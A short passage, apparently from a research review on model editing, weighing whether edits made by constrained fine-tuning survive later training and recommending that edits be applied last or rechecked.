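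Neither study shows how long edits made by constrained fine-tuning last when the model is trained further. Wen and Zhang tested fine-tuning without the constraint, and Cheng and colleagues did not test edits made by fine-tuning. A small weight change might be easier to overwrite, or it might disturb the model less and leave later training less to undo. Until someone tests this, it is safer to make the edits after all other training, or to check every edit again after any later training.
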